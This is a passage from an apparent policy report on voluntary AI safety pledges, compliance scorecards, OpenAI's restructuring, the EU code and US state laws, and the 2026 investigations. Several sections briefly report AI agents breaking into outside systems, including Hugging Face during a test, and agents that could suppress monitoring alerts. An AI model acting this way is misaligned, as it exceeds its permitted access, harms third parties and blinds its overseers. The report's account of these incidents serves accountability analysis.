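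By contrast, one small edit strengthened the text. The Canadian version lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent priorities, and the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification". Somebody apparently argued for that word late in the process, although it is in the preamble and is not binding.

### Which promises were new

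| Pledge | Critics' demands it took up | What signatories were already doing |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Outside testing, rewards for reporting flaws, research on bias and privacy | OpenAI had let outsiders test GPT-4 before its release |
| Seoul, 2024 | Danger thresholds and conditions for stopping | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks |
| White House, 2026 | Outside audits and board oversight | OpenAI had a board committee on safety, and all six companies had frameworks with some form of internal accountability |
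| Paris, 2026 | Incident reporting, shutdown, safe channels for whistleblowers | Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators wider access than the text requires |

The Seoul promises draw most heavily on the work of outside researchers, because thresholds and a commitment to stop were the core of METR's 2023 proposal. Signing took little effort for the three companies that already had frameworks, but the others had to write one.

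*Incumbent Advantage* argued that the signatories of the 2026 accord already ran all the controls it describes. That is plausible for internal monitoring but less plausible for the external auditor, which critics were still requesting in July 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had offered more than an auditor on 12 September, when they promised evaluators employee-level access, so the accord 17 days later committed them to less than they had already promised. It was probably a stronger commitment than Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had made before, since they had not joined in the earlier promise.

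The accord also commits the companies to controls that ensure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine connects this clause to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission. The models' behaviour had made the need for the clause obvious without a critic having to propose it.

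The whistleblower clause in Paris addresses part of the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter, in which employees asked for a protected way to raise concerns with regulators. However, that promise came from policymakers. Companies made no matching promise and only recognised the importance of reporting lines that protect their internal researchers.

### Keeping the 2023 commitments

The White House set up no system for checking whether companies kept the 2023 commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked for themselves in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Two of the four researchers, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on Stanford's transparency index, which uses a similar method.

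The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their wording. The commitment on research into societal risks, for example, became four questions, about whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then looked for answers in what each of the 16 signatories had published about itself up to the end of 2024, using an AI search tool to supplement their own reading. They ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point if its documents showed it had done what it promised, and no point if they didn't or if the researchers found no documents.

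The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%, so most of the promises could be kept in full and documented.

Companies did by far the worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with an average score of 17%. The commitment has three questions, so across the 16 companies that works out to eight of 48 possible points. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all eight, and the other 11 companies scored zero. The promise was a poor fit for some of those 11, which scarcely develop models and have few weights to protect. That does not excuse Meta and Stability AI, which do develop models.

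Early signatories scored higher than late ones. Seven companies signed in July 2023, and six of them (all but Inflection) were also members of the Frontier Model Forum at the time of the study. Each of the six scored at least 60%. The overall average was 53%, so the other ten companies can't have averaged more than about 47%. This doesn't show that signing early made companies keep their word, because the early group contained the richest and most closely watched developers, with large safety teams and long reports on each new model. Apple, which scored lowest, signed in July 2024 and had only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

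### What public evidence cannot show

As with the other scorecards, a company may score low because it disclosed too little, not because it broke a promise, and a high score does not prove good conduct. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues accept this but argue that companies that made such a public promise could disclose more about how they are keeping it without harming their business or security.

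Even when a company is shown to have kept a promise, the promise may not have changed what it did. The researchers' search covered actions since the beginning of 2023, six months or more before anyone signed, so companies may have earned some of their points for things they had done before making the pledge. There is also no comparison group of similar companies that refused to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report, perhaps six months after making a pledge, on what they have done to keep each part of it. Such a report would help show whether the pledge changed anything only if it also described what the company was doing beforehand.

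They also recommended that promises state what evidence would count as keeping them, and that different kinds of company make different promises. The 2026 pledges follow this advice only in part. In Paris, the signatories agreed to publish evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them, which would make some checking easier, but they didn't specify when. The White House accord has no public reporting, and Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same four promises as Anthropic.

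### What happened after Seoul

The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* reports that sixteen companies committed at Seoul to assess their frontier models for potential harms, set thresholds at which the risk becomes intolerable, and neither develop nor deploy a model if they could not reduce the risk. They also had to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Of the four pledges, only this one had a deadline for something outsiders could look up.

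By METR's count, twelve of the twenty companies that eventually signed have published a framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit, though Google DeepMind did so only a few days before. Magic, a small developer of coding software, and Naver followed in the summer of 2024. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI published in February 2025, and METR had also counted NVIDIA's by March. In December 2025, METR's list still did not include six of the original sixteen signatories, namely Mistral, IBM, Samsung, Inflection, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

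Companies published six frameworks in one month, after only two in the previous eight months, which is good evidence that the deadline worked. These companies are based in three countries and sell different things, and it is hard to think of another reason for them to publish at the same time. For some of them, the deadline may have affected only the timing, since critics, customers and European regulators were also asking for frameworks. The deadline also encouraged companies to publish whether or not their frameworks were finished. xAI met it with a draft, and its final version in August was weaker in places.

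Only eight of the twelve frameworks set conditions for halting development, although the Seoul text called for them. So at most eight of the twenty signatories had written down the most important promise, and writing it down does not show that any of them would keep it.

### The dispute over the 2026 accord

Trump called the White House accord "morally binding" when a reporter asked if it was binding at all. He also said he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who stood beside him, described the agreement as a start.

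Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who has long argued for tighter regulation of large companies, answered that self-regulation was "a recipe for disaster". Mitch Jones of Food & Water Action, a group that campaigns against data centres, compared the industry to an arsonist applying to be a firefighter. Clarke expected companies to make and break their promises in secret. Her objection is the most specific of these, and the accord's text supports it, because a company could fail an audit without the public finding out. Jones wants to stop superintelligence and the largest data centres altogether, so a better auditing clause would not have satisfied him.

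The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the accord a "sophisticated, robust self-governance mechanism". It argued that companies can adapt their controls as AI changes and choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. It also argued that if something goes wrong, the audits will help courts distinguish recklessness from an honest accident. In its view, a law requiring such checks would risk being too prescriptive and harming innovation.

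These benefits depend on the auditor being competent and independent, and the companies' freedom to choose had already weakened evaluators' position in that autumn's negotiations. Licensing would not change who pays the auditor, though a licensed auditor would have something to lose by being lenient.

The Cato Institute thinks the accord may be enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception. The commission has long used this power against companies that violate their own privacy policies. It usually first obtains an order telling the company to stop, and can seek large penalties if the company disobeys. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 and to a $5 billion penalty in 2019. An AI company that broke the accord might therefore face no fine unless it also disobeyed an order.

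How well this would work depends on the clause. It is easy to check whether a company has an external auditor or a board committee. It is harder to establish whether its controls are "robust", and the Cato Institute itself asks who would decide that. The clause on hacking may carry the most legal risk, because the companies promised to have controls that ensure their models don't hack. When they signed, Anthropic and OpenAI were investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them, according to an Axios report cited by Common Dreams.

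Enforcement also depends on the commission's willingness to act. The commission was already investigating Anthropic and OpenAI over consumer protection, but its chairman has called the safety campaign a moat against competitors, and the president who signed the accord approves of self-policing. Warren's side therefore has reason to doubt that this administration would punish a company for a lax audit.

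The Cato Institute has the opposite worry, that officials could punish companies too freely. The accord sets out duties for the companies but none for the government, and it doesn't specify which sanctions are available or whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution. The institute cites the administration's treatment of Anthropic, including export controls on its models, as a sign of how officials might use that latitude. Both fears could come true if the government ignored broken promises by companies it liked and pursued companies it didn't.

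Companies that did not sign are a problem for both sides. The Cato Institute notes that a new frontier developer could ignore the accord without consequence, at least until a court decided that it had become the industry's standard practice. Smaller firms had no say in a text that may later bind them, and if Congress turns the accord into law, it will start from a draft that six large companies found acceptable.

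Experts raised similar doubts about the Paris Call. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the statement, but he complained that it provided for no regulators to follow up. He expected it to fail for the same reason as earlier pledges.

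## What changes when critics have legal backing

If a company broke one of the brokered pledges, critics could only complain. But when a demand reaches an official who can block a deal or go to court, the company has to bargain, as OpenAI had to when it tried to free its business from a charity's control.

### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose legal purpose was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with the nonprofit's board in control and a cap on investors' returns. In December 2024 it proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, and the nonprofit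 would hold shares and do charitable work. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and SoftBank had made half of a $40 billion investment depend on it.

In April 2025 two groups of critics appealed to the authorities with different demands. San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* sets out the petition from one group, made up of more than 50 charities, foundations and unions, many of which now campaign as EyesOnOpenAI. They asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt OpenAI's conversion until he had valued the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent charities. They put the value at up to $300 billion. California created large health foundations this way when nonprofit health companies converted in the 1990s. The San Francisco Foundation's head, Fred Blackwell, said the signatories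 did not oppose every conversion, according to KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*.

In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), former OpenAI employees, lawyers and AI experts opposed the company's proposed restructuring, arguing that no amount of money would serve OpenAI's charitable purpose as well as control over a leading AI company.

Both groups relied on charity law. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. Neither attorney general could set AI safety rules under charity law, but both could challenge the restructuring in court while OpenAI's investors waited.

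On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It attributed the decision to hearing from "civic leaders" and to talks with the two attorneys general, but did not name the petitioners (OpenAI, 2025). Ten days later, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told Bonta that the petitioners' legal positions echoed those of competitors who would gain from OpenAI's downfall.

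The attorneys general probably mattered more than the letters. Delaware's Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024, six months before either letter. OpenAI may also have wanted to protect itself from Elon Musk, who tried to take over the company in February 2025. The Financial Times reported that month that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to keep him out.

### What the attorneys general obtained

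In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object, in return for what the critics counted as 20 concessions.

| Safeguard | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Over management | None | It appoints the corporation's directors and must approve safety and security decisions |
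| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Profits above the investors' cap | Go to the nonprofit | Cap removed | Cap removed |
| Nonprofit's stake | About 2%, plus profits above the cap | About $30 billion, by press reports | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares if the company's value rises tenfold |
| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes | Almost none | Over the nonprofit's powers and the concessions |

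OpenAI's most valuable safety concession involves the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's board. Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair can't sit on the corporation's board. The committee could already halt releases, so OpenAI gave up only the chance to weaken that power.

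OpenAI can change its safety framework at any time, but it can't end its agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta without his consent. A San Francisco court hears any disputes. OpenAI must give Bonta 21 days' notice before the nonprofit agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a cut in its own powers, and he can hire experts to review the change at OpenAI's expense. By the cost test, these terms gave an outsider more than any safety framework had.

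Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the restructuring a substantial improvement on the first plan, though still contrary to the nonprofit's mission. With one exception, the same people sat on the boards of the nonprofit and the company, so directors who are supposed to restrain the company also help to run it. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the two organisations were tied together "not just at the hips but at the ankles". The nonprofit could also be less willing to delay a model because its right to extra shares rewards rapid growth.

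The sum set aside for charity was larger than early reports had suggested, but OpenAI's own foundation kept it. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) complained in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that no independent appraiser had confirmed that the price was fair. Delaware did get independent financial advice from the investment bank Moelis, which it hired to analyse the deal. California's agreement, however, states that Bonta relied on OpenAI's information, including its assurance that the deal was fair. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition was still asking for an independent valuation in May 2026, in *CA Attorney General Must Revisit His Deal with OpenAI*.

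Officials with legal power also have their own priorities. The first term in California's agreement keeps OpenAI's headquarters in the state, which neither group of critics had made central to its case. According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, both attorneys general used the pending review in September 2025 to press OpenAI about chatbots that harm children. On that subject they obtained only a promise to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce the risks to teenagers.

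### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Companies can also use subpoenas to legally compel their critics to provide documents or testimony. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI sent subpoenas in 2025 to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's court battle with Musk. The San Francisco Foundation received one, according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*.

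Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the campaign group Encode, was sitting down to dinner when a sheriff's deputy served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode had three full-time staff, had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and was promoting SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces the subpoena's nine requests. Most concerned possible links with Musk or Meta, but one was for all documents about OpenAI's governance and another was for all documents about SB 53, whether or not they involved Musk.

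Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding Encode and whether competitors were involved. He also said that such subpoenas are routine, that lawyers ask for "all" documents and then negotiate, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. His account explains the questions about Musk, but it is a poor explanation for the request about SB 53, even if lawyers do start with broad requests, because a tiny charity has to pay for the negotiation or refuse and risk a court fight. Calvin refused to hand over his private communications and said OpenAI never replied to his objection.

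Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, also received a subpoena, though he said his group had no part in Musk's case. Kwon replied that the group had campaigned in support of Musk's position. Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* reports that Johnston later said insurers refused to cover the group because of the publicity. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

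The subpoenas do not seem to have silenced these groups. SB 53 passed, and Calvin signed the critics' assessment of the restructuring. But other small groups may have decided to stay out of such disputes without anyone knowing.

### Europe's code of practice

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses must find another way to satisfy the European Commission that it complies with the Act.

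Independent experts wrote three drafts and a final version of the code, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that the large developers had been invited to special workshops with the drafters, while civil society groups mostly had to compete for attention in crowded online meetings. One practical argument for the workshops was that the developers would have to carry out the measures and could refuse to sign. Companies complained mainly about the text, which Meta said created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

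The drafts became narrower on rights. The first listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, but the third moved it to a list of risks that developers were only asked to consider. The final version has four compulsory categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last category goes against the companies' preferences. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own framework in April 2025, then signed a code that required it to assess manipulation.

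Much of the safety chapter resembles the companies' own frameworks. Developers set risk tiers based on what a model can do, decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires, protect the model from theft and do not proceed if the risk is unacceptable. The code adds duties that most frameworks lacked. Developers must justify how much risk they accept and report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They must send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but they only have to publish summaries, and only where this helps to reduce the risk.

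Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission was due to gain the power to fine these developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, enough to matter in a decision about a release.

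### What California and New York added

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Subject | Typical company framework | SB 53 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger thresholds and safeguards | The company chooses them | The company chooses them, publishes them and must follow them | Makes the company's own policy binding |
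| Changing the policy | At any time | At any time, but with published reasons within 30 days | New duty to explain |
| Outside evaluators | Optional | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used them | New duty to disclose |
| Risks from internal use | Often little coverage | Regular summaries of risk assessments to the state | New duty to report |
| Safety incidents | Often no fixed deadline | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New duty to report |
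| Employees who report dangers | Varies | Protection from retaliation, and an anonymous channel at large developers | New right |
| False statements about catastrophic risk | No specific penalty | Prohibited | New liability |

SB 53 gives outsiders more information and makes companies' promises enforceable, but it lets each company decide what to promise. If a company raises a threshold far enough that its latest model falls below it, the law requires the company to publish a reason, but not a good one. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

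The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company with these duties, and far less for OpenAI or Anthropic. A company might rather pay it than delay a valuable model. The risk of being investigated by the attorney general and losing public trust may be a stronger deterrent.

New York's RAISE Act started out stronger than California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating amendments that replaced most of it with language close to California's. The final law, due to take effect in January 2027, requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office. Legislators in both states kept the disclosure duties and dropped the provision that would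 have most restricted companies' decisions, much as companies had done when responding to scorecards.

Encode, one of the critics, helped draft SB 53. OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking for a more lenient arrangement, which by Calvin's account would have waived the law's requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. Kwon said the company's comments were an attempt to harmonise the bill with other standards.

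### The investigations of 2026

The agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 gave officials a concrete harm to investigate. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers from OpenAI. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and had issued a subpoena by the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

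Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. His two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and the law of public nuisance, both general laws much older than SB 53. A public nuisance is conduct that harms or endangers a whole community, and California argues that the danger from OpenAI's unsafe testing outweighed the testing's social value.

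*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta has asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct. These remedies could cost much more than the fines, which *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) lists as $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 incidents in the complaint as one violation by both named defendants, the fines would total $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted each misled customer separately.

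One of the defendants is the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that Bonta had insisted a year earlier should keep control of safety. The restructuring agreement had preserved its committee's power to halt releases, but the Hugging Face agents were running in a test, before any release. The committee could also review how OpenAI developed its models, which gave it a way to intervene, but the agreement didn't ensure that it would.

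OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. That is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. OpenAI had itself told Bonta's office about the 80 incidents, and Bonta also cited the company's finding that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts. If courts punish companies mainly for what they disclose, other developers may look less hard for problems or describe them more vaguely. SB 53's reporting duties reduce this risk, but only for incidents serious enough to fall under the law.

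California has economic reasons to treat the AI industry gently. AI companies there attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which suggests that the break-in had changed the politics. Both claims were allegations that no court had ruled on when he filed the case.

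The Federal Trade Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic for possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the commission confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed both companies. According to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, it wanted documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy, along with some marketing material, and planned to question top executives. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission also planned to compel testimony from METR, which had audited some of the incidents, so evaluators who work with companies may be drawn into investigations too. The commission has announced no finding against either company.

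### Whether the leaders want rules that only they can meet

Some of the companies under investigation had asked for binding rules themselves. In 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that Congress regulate the most powerful models somewhat like aircraft. A qualified third party, either a public agency or a private organisation authorised by the government, would test every model above a threshold of computing power for dangers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

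David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The newsletter AI Central, which published *Incumbent Advantage*, makes the economic argument that the leading developers already have safety teams, outside testing and board committees, while mid-sized rivals, independent researchers and developers of open models would have to set all this up from scratch.

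If compulsory testing cost $30 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.06% of its revenue on tests, and one with revenue of $750 million would spend 4%. The burden could be heavier still for open models. Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it. An open model's release can't be reversed, so a regulator might demand more proof before allowing it.

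Amodei responded to the accusation in October 2025 by noting that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. His response is convincing for SB 53 but less convincing for the 2026 proposal, whose threshold depends on computing power, because a new company with little revenue but a rich investor could train a model above it.

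Amodei also had to explain why Anthropic wanted stronger rules than before. In 2024 it had asked California to weaken SB 1047, in part by removing the state's power to act before a disaster, though it later judged that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Amodei argues that nobody knew then what form the risks would take, so early rules might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He therefore supported disclosure laws first, in California, New York and Illinois, and moved on to binding tests once it was clear that models could threaten cybersecurity. This sequence is reasonable, but it also meant that Anthropic accepted a power to block models only after it had become one of the companies best able to pass the tests.

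The lobbying record doesn't support the idea that the leading companies planned this together. OpenAI sought an exemption from SB 53, while Anthropic supported the bill. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state regulation, and Meta set up groups of its own. Much of the industry also backed Senator Ted Cruz's attempt to have federal law override state AI laws, which won fewer than 50 votes in the Senate. Companies that wanted expensive rules to keep out rivals would be unlikely to spend so much money trying to avoid them.

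Some proposals look self-serving, though. OpenAI's proposed exemption would have helped companies that already worked with federal testers, and most of those companies were large. AI Central reports that OpenAI had dropped its opposition to California's safety bills by September 2026, although Kwon maintained that it had never opposed SB 53. The draft bill that Anthropic promoted in October 2026 would have let the government halt a model only through a judge and only when a disaster was imminent, a narrower power than Amodei had described.

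A legal power to block dangerous models would probably cost the leading developers more than it would cost their rivals, because the leaders usually reach dangerous capabilities first and lose the most revenue when a release is late. Anthropic's support for such a power is therefore fairly good evidence that the company is sincere. Its support for mandatory testing is weaker evidence, because the leaders can spread the cost of testing over many more customers.

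The choice of evaluators could matter as much as the cost. If Congress authorised private testers, one candidate would be Accenture's Faculty, which Anthropic already pays as its first embedded evaluator. A smaller developer might then have to buy approval from a firm that depends on its largest competitor. A public agency funded by a levy on revenue would remove that conflict of interest and much of the disadvantage smaller developers face. Amodei's proposal allows for a public agency but doesn't require one.

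## Whose concerns are taken up and whose are not

Critics have asked AI companies to address much more than catastrophic accidents, and how likely the companies are to act depends a good deal on the subject.

### Five concerns in five frameworks

To compare subjects, this section applies one rule to the safety frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025. A concern counts as taken up if the framework names it as a danger in its own right and states a level of ability or a test result that obliges the company to add safeguards or stop. Indirect protection doesn't count, so a threshold for biological weapons isn't treated as one for harm to children, even though a pandemic would kill children. The section notes promises in other company documents separately, then applies the cost test to the main demand.

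| Concern | Frameworks with such a trigger | Promises elsewhere | Who pressed for it | What accepting it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for weapons | 5 of 5 | Usage rules | METR, government testing institutes | Safeguards, some delayed releases |
| Loss of control | 4 of 5 | Monitoring, embedded evaluators | METR, Apollo Research, employees, pause campaigners | Halted training, computing power for monitors |
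| Harm to children and vulnerable users | 0 of 5 | Parental controls, rules for model behaviour | Bereaved parents, attorneys general | Age checks, less use by young people |
| Discrimination and labour | 0 of 5 | General policies on responsible AI | Academics, rights groups, unions | Audits of many separate uses, better pay for data workers |
| Military use | 0 of 5 | Usage rules, looser since 2024 | Employees, rights groups | Defence contracts |

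The figure for loss of control includes OpenAI and Anthropic, which set thresholds for AI that can speed up AI research, partly because people might lose control of the result. A stricter count could include only xAI and Google DeepMind. Meta had no such threshold in 2025, but by July 2026 the Future of Life Institute had credited it with provisions on loss of control.

A zero means that the subject is missing from the frameworks, but the company may still address it elsewhere. Microsoft, for example, includes fairness and inclusiveness in its Responsible AI Standard, which covers its products generally. But none of the five frameworks requires a company to hold back a model because it is biased or harms lonely teenagers.

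Children's safety has advanced mainly through the courts. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. About a week later, the company announced parental controls. Similar claims against OpenAI and Google have multiplied since. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute began grading how companies respond to harms attributed to their products.

### Four open letters

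Critics also disagree about which subjects matter most. Pielemeier compared four open letters from the second half of 2026. He directs the Global Network Initiative, a human rights organisation that co-leads the project behind one of the letters, so he is not a neutral judge.

| Letter | Who signed | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" (July) | 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies | US government help in building the means to slow AI research |
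| "Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators" (September) | More than 200 academics, evaluators and civil society representatives | Independent evaluators inside every frontier company |
| "Trust Needs Evidence" (October) | 141 academics, civil society leaders, and company and government staff | Evaluations that are comparable between countries |
| "Centering Human Rights in AI Governance" (October) | 84 academics, civil society organisations and technical experts, mainly from the Global Majority | Laws and company conduct based on international human rights law |

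The Global Majority means the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions, who together make up most of the world's population. All four letters respond to the speed of AI development and call for independent oversight, and three also call for shared standards. They differ on what overseers should examine. The September letter focuses on the companies' models and safety practices, while the human rights letter also covers people who may never use a frontier model.

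According to MAP-AI, the project that published it, the letter welcomes warnings from AI executives and employees but insists they should reinforce older concerns, not displace them. The concerns it lists are discriminatory outputs, exploitation of data workers, the environmental effects of new infrastructure, surveillance, and military uses that break the laws of war. It asks leading AI companies to adopt, or apply more fully, three existing codes: the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies, and the Global Network Initiative's principles.

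These codes would require a different kind of search from the one in the safety frameworks, where a company starts with a model and examines what it can do. Testing a model's skill in biology, for example, won't reveal that a contractor underpays the people who label its training data. Under the UN principles, a company starts with the people its business might harm, including its suppliers' workers, and has to prevent the harm or help put it right.

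The letter appeared on 2 October, so it is too soon to judge it by companies' response. But academics and campaigners had documented most of these harms for years before the companies wrote their 2025 frameworks, which left those harms out. Google and Microsoft accepted some human rights commitments when they helped found the Global Network Initiative in 2008, long before anyone proposed a capability threshold. They kept those commitments separate from their later ones on capability thresholds.

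Many of the people with these concerns have little power over the companies. Venturini and Meira (2026), in *From the AI Accountability Gap to a Global Accountability Infrastructure*, point out that large technology companies have more resources than some countries, and that the same AI system can face strict scrutiny in one country and almost none in another. Selznick's account of informal co-optation would predict that companies are less likely to take up the concerns of people with little power over them. A data worker in Nairobi cannot damage a company as easily as a senior researcher in San Francisco, who can resign, or California's attorney general, who can sue.

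Governments have not reliably taken up the concerns that companies leave out. More than 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi. Anzabi (2026), in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, complains that the declaration called for "industry-led voluntary measures" without rights standards or any means of holding companies to account.

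Some rights groups blame the catastrophic-risk agenda for the neglect of present abuses. Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact* says that fear of "science fiction risks that will never materialize" takes energy away from regulating those abuses. That prediction was always risky, and it is hard to defend for loss of control now that OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face. The claim that catastrophic risks draw attention away from other concerns has more support. In 2023, The Conversation noted that letters from Canadian artists and civil liberties groups had received less attention than the call for a six-month pause. In 2024, CASMI's *The Open Letter* criticized former OpenAI employees for writing about non-disclosure agreements instead of bias and inequality, although the protections they wanted could also help someone who reports bias.

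The camps overlap more than this suggests. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*). The Future of Life Institute, which works mainly on catastrophic risks, now grades companies on military use too.

### Asking the public how models should behave

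Three companies have asked outsiders to help write a different kind of document, which describes how a model should treat its users. Anthropic calls its version a constitution. During training, a model compares possible answers against the constitution's principles and learns to prefer the ones that fit.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, tried writing a constitution with the public. The team came from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project. They recruited a sample of 1,002 US adults that matched the population by age, gender, income and region, and turned away people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and after 30 votes they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

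The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they considered out of scope, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which the model had no way of doing. That left 275 statements. Software then sorted the voters into two groups with similar opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the share of each group that agreed:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

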